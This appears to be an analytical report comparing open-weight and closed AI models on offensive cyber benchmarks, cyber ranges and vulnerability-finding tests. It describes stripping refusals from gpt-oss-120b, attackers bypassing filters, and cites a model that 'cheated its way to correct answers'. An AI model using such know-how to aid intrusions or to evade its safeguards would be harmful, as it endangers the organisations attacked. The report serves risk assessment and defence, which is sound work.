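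Even so, 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in April because of its abilities. Different teams ran the two tests, so the comparison is approximate. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, also likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, but two government bodies also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. In September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

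If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the lag on exploit-building was about four months. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag using its Cyber ECI, the cyber counterpart to its general index. It dates an open-weight model by when the best closed model first had the same score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. AISI and CAISI had placed GLM-5.2, a much weaker model on ExploitBench, at roughly the same point. The institutes and Epoch AI are evidently not measuring quite the same ability, so the change from "four months" in July to "six to seven" in October does not show that open-weight models are falling behind.

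The lag behind closed models is harder to estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on general tests in late 2026. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data while preserving the model's general programming skills, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered version therefore failed twice as often, though it still beat its predecessor. These scores can't be turned into a lag without results for closed models on the same test. They do show that the best open-weight model for general work may not be the best for an attacker, and that a developer can choose to widen the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability.

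### Measuring in hours of human work

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, rated models by how long a task they can complete, a scale that doesn't depend on matching one model with another. The method comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems this way, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Skilled people do the tasks first, and their times are used to measure difficulty. The researchers then fit a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

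Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and estimated the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours. It found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GLM-5, an open-weight model released within a week of those two, lagged the frontier by 5.7 months. That lag is one doubling time, so GLM-5 could do tasks about half as long, or a little over an hour and a half.

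These time horizons depend heavily on how the test is run. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks in June 2025. He found a doubling time of about five months, similar to Lyptus's, but a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. At that pace, the horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026, far less than three hours. Peters gave each model only one attempt, and such differences in testing probably explain more of the jump than progress does.

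The token limit also affects results. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between GLM-5 and the frontier. Some of the gain may come from having a second try. But the result suggests that an attacker who gives a slightly older model more tokens and attempts could outperform one who gives the latest model fewer, at least on tasks where failure has no consequences.

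### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks combined | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The estimates of the lag are closer than they look, because a single match between an open-weight model and a closed one can be wrong by months. The estimates also cover different models, and the lag changes with each release. It is shortest on the day an open-weight model catches up, then grows until the next one is released.

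Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tasks. Finding a flaw, building an exploit and working through a network are separate skills, and GLM-5.3's two very different scores show how much the choice can matter. A model can also score higher on a public benchmark because its developer trained it for that test or because the answers leaked into its training data. CAISI's software tests hint at this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview 89.6%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. PortBench may also be harder, which could explain some of the wider gap. The forum discussion *how far behind are open models* gives an example of a long lag on a single test. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, did worse on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 than Grok 4, a closed model from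 July 2025.

Test scores can also understate an open-weight model's ability if the model is run badly. Hosting companies sometimes serve compressed copies or use unsuitable settings, which can lower the scores. To avoid this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce Zhipu's published scores on two other tests.

Which dates to use in the calculation is also debatable. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Measuring the lag between release dates therefore makes Chinese developers look closer to the American ones than they are. That is a fair objection when ranking laboratories, but release dates are the better choice for judging uplift, because an outside attacker can't use an unreleased model.

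Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. It estimated that the general lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, while the cyber lag was six to seven months in October. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February in hacking but only GPT-5.2, from December, overall. There are nonetheless good reasons why the cyber lag could be longer. The April jump was especially large in hacking, so open-weight developers had more to catch up on there. They also compete for customers mainly on programming and general benchmarks, and some, like Moonshot, now deliberately hold back hacking ability. Lags can be longer than the general average in other areas too. On a test of reading furniture-assembly instructions, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind.

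### What an attacker can actually use

To measure the most each model could do, CAISI tested the closed models without the filters and other system safeguards on the public versions. The joint test of Kimi K3 did the same. The reported gap is therefore between an open-weight model and a closed model that hardly anyone can use in that form, and Mythos Preview wasn't available to the public at all.

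Suppose, hypothetically, that a closed model without filters completes 60% of a set of exploit-building tasks and an open-weight model completes 40%. If filters cut an ordinary user's success rate with the closed model to 15%, that user would do 25 points better with the open-weight model, even though it is 20 points less capable. The real difference depends on how well the filters work and whether the attacker can bypass them or get approved access. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked its refusals. An open-weight model four months behind the best closed models could be the most capable one available to someone who can't use them.

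The tests may also understate what open-weight models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks its results are slightly low for that reason. An attacker with the weights can also train the model on hacking tasks, which a user of a closed model normally can't do without the developer's permission. CAISI tested every model with its trained-in refusals intact, so it didn't measure modified copies either.

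But the testers were also more skilled than many attackers. They had powerful servers, a working harness that gave the model its tools, and tasks with a known solution and an automatic check for success. A beginner who downloads GLM-5.2 has none of these. The scores probably understate what an expert team could do with a model it has adapted, and overstate what a beginner could do with an unmodified one.

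### From months to break-ins

A lag in months doesn't translate into a difference in attack success, because the same number of months can mean a small difference in ability or a large one. The conversion depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In terms of time horizons,

$$\frac{\text{open horizon}}{\text{closed horizon}} = 2^{-\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

UK AISI estimates that, before Mythos Preview, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete doubled every 4.1 to 5.0 months. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, an open-weight model four months behind the best closed model can handle tasks 54% as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks 34% as long. If the doubling time were ten months, a model four months behind could handle tasks 76% as long.

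The lag can therefore shrink while the relative difference in horizons grows. For example, if the lag falls from eight months to five while the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the open-weight model's horizon drops from 50% to 42% of the frontier model's.

Time horizons measure performance on individual tasks, but a break-in requires several in sequence, so a modest difference in reliability per task can become a large difference in the chance of success. If an attack needs four technical steps, a model that completes each with 90% reliability has a 66% chance of completing all four, while a model with 70% reliability has a 24% chance. But if the intruder enters with a stolen password and only has to reuse it on a neglected server, both models may be good enough, in which case the lag makes no difference. The lag also makes no difference when a security team stops the attack,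 but none of these benchmark tasks includes a defender.

AISI draws a narrower conclusion from the lag and treats it as time to prepare. If the best closed models can do something today, defenders have months before anyone can do it with a model that nobody supervises. This conclusion doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, but it does assume that companies act within those months. An Epoch AI report from 29 October 2026 shows how little time they may have. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These were real flaws in current software, so this is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score. A company whose staff used the browser could not have protected itself by updating promptly, because the update had not been released yet.

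## Small models on ordinary hardware

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but like the other open-weight models that come closest to the best closed ones, it needs data-centre hardware to run. Models that run on a gaming PC are roughly a hundred times smaller, so the large models' benchmark scores don't apply to them.

### Parameters and memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all its parameters in fast memory, usually on a graphics card. The amount of memory depends on how many parameters there are and how precisely the computer stores each one:

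$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but loses some detail, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
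|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A model needs memory for the text it is working on as well as for its weights. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that compares open-weight models, puts Google's Gemma 4 31B at about 20 GB in 4-bit form, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card. The largest models that one consumer card can hold have roughly 20 to 35 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, would need about sixty 24 GB cards even at 4 bits.

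CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia data-centre chips. It used an 8-bit version because Zhipu appears to serve the model in that form, and saw no sign that the compression had reduced performance much.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's two open-weight models from August 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion respectively. These "active" parameters largely determine a model's speed and price, but the rest must also be in memory, so a cheap model isn't necessarily a small one. gpt-oss-120b costs very little to use through a hosting company, but it doesn't fit on a gaming graphics card. A desktop with plenty of ordinary memory can run it more slowly.

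### The consumer-hardware lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1, one of the best closed models of December 2024.

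Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The estimate is also based on tests of general ability, which include no hacking tasks. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had published newer estimates of the lag for the largest open-weight models, but not for models that run on consumer hardware.

### Writing and sorting

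Small models come closest to matching large ones on short, repetitive tasks with a fixed form. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to pick the right software tool from more than ten thousand. The model beat one fifty times its size on a standard test of that skill. *Exstill* also cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the requests that three agent systems send to large ones, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

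Some security tasks are narrow, such as matching bug reports to the right type of weakness. IBM trained models of 4 to 20 billion parameters for this kind of work. Its 20-billion-parameter model came first at the matching task and its 4-billion-parameter model came second, according to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. AISLE is a security company that argues for small models, but the result fits with the other evidence on narrow tasks.

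The best public measure of how well models do ordinary writing is how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. Epoch AI's data from August 2025 include ratings from a website where visitors compare anonymous answers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba was rated 1,382, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, was rated 1,461. The 79-point gap means people would choose GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

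Writing a deceptive email or summarizing stolen documents probably doesn't require the quality that small models lack. But this is a weak argument that a new small model would give attackers additional help, since older ones already wrote fluently.

### Recognising a flaw

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several old flaws the model had found in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether cheaper models could spot them too. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, whose own AI system finds and fixes flaws. He gave eight models only the relevant piece of code. Most of the models were open-weight, and at least three were small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. All eight spotted the most prominent flaw, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system.

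Results were much worse on a subtler flaw. gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, but gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B did not. Qwen3 32B had rated the severity of the first flaw exactly right but described the second piece of code as robust. Several models also proposed plausible ways to exploit the first flaw, but Fort didn't test any of them.

A reader pointed out that a model that calls all code dangerous would also pass the first test, and Fort then gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Across the six models he ran three times each, 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a model that caught every flaw but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw it found.

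The main objection to the test is that Fort had already done the hardest part, which is finding the relevant code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search, partly because some of his prompts hinted at what to look for. He argues that a good harness narrows the search to small pieces of code anyway.

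### Searching a whole system

Fort built such a harness and described the results in *System Over Model*. It gives a model every file in a program, one at a time, and then has the model review its own findings over several rounds. He first tried it on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines long. The table shows the number of correct answers in three tries, before and after the change of method:

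| Model | Flawed piece, no harness | Repaired piece, no harness | Flawed file, with harness | Repaired file, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two smaller models missed the flaw more often when they had to find it in a whole file. But gpt-oss-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired code every time, now got it right in all three tries. Three tries is a very small sample. The last column also considers only false alarms about this one flaw, so a model could have scored 3 while raising false alarms about other flaws.

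Fort then ran the harness on the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 most promising ones with coding assistants and found several real bugs, including one about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

This is a good answer to the haystack objection, but it doesn't fully apply to a local model. The full search used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest closed model at the time, and people did the final sorting. AISLE also worked on many files at once. At the same speed of about a minute per file, one machine handling them one at a time would need 24 days.

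Fort argues that a cheap model can make up for its lower intelligence by reading everything, while an expensive model has to choose where to look. This works only for flaws the cheap model has some chance of recognising. Fort expects his simple harness to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar repeated the search with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, both of which fit on one consumer graphics card. This time the search covered the part of FreeBSD around the known flaw, about 50 files. Neither model reported the flaw on the first run. Gemma had hallucinated a safety check that wasn't in the code.

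On re-runs, however, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 attempts at the file, including five that used a compressed copy on local hardware. gpt-oss-20b kept the finding through its review stage in 11 of 14 attempts. One failure is therefore weak evidence that a small model can't do the task, and an attacker searching code offline can try as often as they like.

False alarms were a more persistent problem. In the first run, 30 of Gemma's findings passed the automatic review, but when clearbluejar checked them all by hand, only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw in question. An additional stage, in which the same model checked whether an outside attacker could reach the code, cut the 30 findings to five. For gpt-oss-20b, it cut 21 to four. In a separate check with Gemma's pipeline, the stage kept the known flaw all five times.

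clearbluejar designed that stage after seeing the results, so it may work less well on unfamiliar software. Even so, it removed most of the hand-checking without any change to the model. Building a harness like this takes skill, but both researchers published theirs, and the next user doesn't have to repeat the work. Defenders can use them too.

All these tests gave the models source code. An attacker can get the source code for open-source software that a major company uses, but rarely for the company's own systems. A small model could plausibly help find a flaw in the open-source software, but the attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working exploit and find a company that runs the affected version.

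### Many steps in a row

Exploiting a flaw means acting on a live system and adjusting to its responses. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), who works for the security firm TrustedSec, tested six models of 24 to about 87 billion parameters against a practice website with deliberate weaknesses. Each model attempted each of eight simple tasks 100 times. Success rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%, well above the 60 to 70% he had expected, and the largest model ranked only fourth.

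Those figures overstate how well small models perform in general. All six models could describe the practice website before the test began, so some of their success may come from memory. McGrath had also dropped three smaller models because they couldn't use the tools reliably. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw without difficulty.

The models failed on tasks where each step depended on the one before. Qwen3.5 27B, the second-best model overall, failed all 256 of its attempts to extract data from the website's database. It could start such an attack but not finish it. McGrath deliberately used a bare harness with no memory management, and he suspects this contributed to the failures. Anthropic's Claude Code solved all his tasks in under ten minutes, but it has both a much more thorough harness and a frontier model, so the comparison can't show how much each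 contributed.

Other researchers have seen the same gap between knowledge and execution. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports that Tarun Koyalwar, who studied how AI agents make decisions during hacking tasks, traced many failures to poor execution by models that had the relevant knowledge. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares an older system that ran Kimi K2.5 with human help and a newer one that ran Claude Opus 4.8 by itself. The newer system broke into all three practice targets, and the older one broke into one. In the stalled runs that the team could review, the older system had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a plan.

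Kimi K2.5 is far too large to run on a gaming card, so poor planning isn't limited to small models. The model, the harness and the degree of autonomy all changed between the two systems, and Lovelace and colleagues say they can't attribute the improvement to any one of these changes. But their diagnosis suggests a limit on what a harness can do. It can store evidence and show it to the model again, but the model still has to infer what follows from it.

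*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), from a related team at the University of Virginia, is the most direct test of a small model working alone. An 8-billion-parameter local model attacked a practice machine in an isolated laboratory, with no human operator or cloud service. The model took full control through some of the machine's services but completed only 10.9% of its tasks. It invented commands, misread results and repeated actions that had already failed.

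Each task was a separate way into the same machine, and an intruder needs only one to work, so 10.9% is not the chance of breaking in. But its designers had made the machine easy to attack, and the harness ranked the model's options and blocked many of its mistakes. You et al. conclude that a small model can already run the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, but not reliably.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

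Most of these researchers used models as they had downloaded them, but a determined attacker could train one further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous such training could make the larger version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that didn't refuse requests, then trained it on 264 hacking puzzles using OpenAI's own methods.

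After the training, the model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. Removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused any of the hacking tests. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and several ways of giving the model more attempts or choices, but none added more than four percentage points.

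The model would need an estimated 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded group could make that many tries when searching code on its own computers. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the group.

On five small simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. That was reassuring in 2025, but a test that every model fails can't show which is more dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the internal safety group's conclusion that even after this training, the model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

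The study probably came close to the most that this kind of training could get out of gpt-oss-120b at the time. Its results are a less reliable upper limit on what an attacker could do with the model, because the training puzzles included no unknown flaws in real software and the harness was simple. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged both weaknesses. They also didn't train the other open-weight models this way, so the study doesn't show how gpt-oss would compare with equally modified rivals.

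The way the models failed is another reason not to apply the result to newer models. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The models managed their time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon. Developers have since worked hard on these weaknesses, because they also make models worse at ordinary programming. On one set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI's score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it had rated all its models below "High" for hacking ability. A year later it rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", which is below its top level, "Critical", according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

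Those are closed models, and far larger than anything a gaming card can hold. If the lag of up to a year that Epoch AI reported also applied to hacking, a gaming card could by now run a model as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. McGrath's results from April 2026 make that doubtful for long operations, although the models may have been capable of more than they showed in his bare harness. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

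## Simulated company networks and realistic trials

To break into a company, a model has to keep track of what it has found, choose its next step and recover from failures, often for many hours. Testers can test this on a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, accounts and services, but not with separate puzzles. They give the model a goal and let it work without help.

The same model can perform very differently on the two kinds of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level puzzles 73% of the time but completed the institute's main range in only three of ten attempts. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticises puzzles for poorly representing the monitoring a real intruder has to avoid. AISI's main range represents that monitoring poorly too.

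### "The Last Ones"

That range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords, spreading to other machines and, finally, taking the company's data. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

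Each model usually gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The table combines AISI's results from April with those that UK AISI and CAISI published in July:

| Model | Access | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 of 10 |
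| Strongest US models in July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Kimi K3 also completed the range once, three months after a closed model first did. The two institutes concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because failed runs also count towards it.

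A simple model of the range shows what these averages imply. Suppose an AI model has the same chance *p* of passing each step and stops at its first failure. Then

$$\text{average steps} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{complete run}) = p^{32}$$

An average of 17 steps corresponds to a *p* of about 95.8%, and an average of 28.5 to about 99.3%. Kimi K3 would therefore fail at about one step in 24 and the leading models at about one in 140. With that difference of 3.5 percentage points per step, Kimi K3 would complete about 25% of its runs and the leading models about 80%.

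Both figures are higher than the real results. The difference could be chance, because there were so few runs, but the steps also differ in difficulty. TechInformed notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A run that reaches step 17 has therefore completed more than half of the steps but less than half of the work.

The runs are cheap. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run would cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even then. Repeating the run would add little if V4-Pro stopped at the same obstacle each time.

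Repeated runs would help more with Kimi K3. If its true chance of completing the range is 10% and the runs are independent, 22 runs would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on a monitored company wouldn't be independent, however.

### Why a model stalls

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that it can't tell from this pattern whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. AISI also has far fewer ranges than single tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence of the lag between open and closed models.

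If GLM-5.2 fails because it lacks a skill, the attacker needs a better model or an expert for that step. If it fails because it loses track of the plan, a better harness or a person who checks on it every few hours might be enough. A moderately skilled criminal working with the model could then get much further than the model did alone. AISI's test measures autonomous attacks, so it can't rule this out.

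Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show a weakness with industrial systems. A later version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed The Last Ones six times, compared with three for the first version.

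The token limit can stop a model too. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

### Booz Allen's index

The best evidence that stalls are partly a harness problem comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is an American contractor that sells cyber security services, and it announced the report together with a product for defending against AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its test still has some good features, because Booz Allen ran 18 American and Chinese models under the same conditions, repeated each test, and scored the models on their actions as recorded in the network's logs.

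The firm's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores:

$$\text{CWI} = \frac{\text{vulnerability research score} + \text{kill chain attainment score}}{2}$$

The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing its source code. The other score measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an attack, from scouting to full administrative control. The model attempts the attack both with a stolen login and without one. Some of the September 2026 results were:

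| Model | Finding flaws | Carrying out an attack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 19 | 9 |

GLM-5.2 did better than Kimi K3 at carrying out an attack and took full control of the network at least once, which Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 had got six steps further on The Last Ones. Which of two similar models does better can evidently depend on the network, so neither test alone is enough for a company to judge which open-weight model to worry about most.

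The smallest model in the table, Qwen3.6-35B, is near the limit of what a gaming graphics card can hold. It sometimes got into the network but went no further, and it scored zero on finding flaws. This fits the other evidence that small models can manage parts of an attack but struggle to complete one.

Booz Allen also found that models did much better on planted flaws than on real ones. Nearly every model found a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program. On a real, previously unknown flaw in a large piece of software, nine leading models scored zero, and only Anthropic's most capable models identified it. AISI built a route into The Last Ones for the model to find, so the results could overstate what the same models would do in a network without one.

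Booz Allen gave the models no harness for the main ranking. When it gave one to Claude Sonnet, a cheaper Anthropic model, the combination "rivaled" Claude Mythos. The report gives no score for the combination, so how close it came is unclear. Booz Allen also reported that most models stalled just short of a full takeover, and that fairly simple supporting software closed the gap for weaker ones. The firm had not tested open-weight models with a well-tuned harness, so their scores in the table are closer to what an attacker could get with little effort than to the most these models can do.

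Booz Allen expanded the ranking to 30 models in its October update. GLM-5.3-Flash, which users can run on their own computers, came seventh. It scored 70 for carrying out an attack, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in September and 86 for the best American one. Claude Opus 5 took the lead after gaining full administrative control in every attempt.

Some closed models refused the attack tasks because Booz Allen's accounts lacked special permission, so the ranking partly measures refusals. It is therefore a poor guide to the models' capabilities, though a better one to what an ordinary user could get them to do.

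### A hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, and its security controls are stronger. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automatic protection on its machines. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

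AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

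So models have now succeeded on a network without deliberate weaknesses. But the range was easier to attack than a real company in some ways. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, although the models still had no login. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. Those omissions removed possible ways in as well as obstacles, so their overall effect is unclear.

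AISI tested no open-weight model on Zero Energy, but Irregular's results allow an indirect comparison. Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of attacks in simulated networks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every attempt at those three, its average across the benchmark would be 23%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

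If Irregular used the same scenarios for all three, GLM-5.3 was weaker at this work than a model that failed Zero Energy every time, so it would probably have failed too, at least without a better harness or human help. This comparison doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out later. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) between March and June 2027, though that lag has varied a lot between tests.

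The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AISI had tested the models without their safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models.

### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy's automatic protection could block some actions, but nobody was watching the alarms. This matters more the longer an attack takes.

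If, for illustration, a team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an intruder, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1% chance of going unnoticed. The chance would be about 20% for an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, and 57% for that model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. In an undefended range, all three count equally as successes.

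Public tests with active defences are still rare, and most results come from companies that sell such defences. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes experiments run with the University of Naples Federico II and a company that runs simulated networks. The researchers added defensive AI agents that watched the network, closed off routes and changed its rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up.

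Booz Allen reports that its own methods for deceiving an attacking model cut attackers' success by more than 95%. If that reduction applied to a model that would otherwise always succeed, the model would still succeed in up to 5% of attempts. A model that has learned to expect deception might do better.

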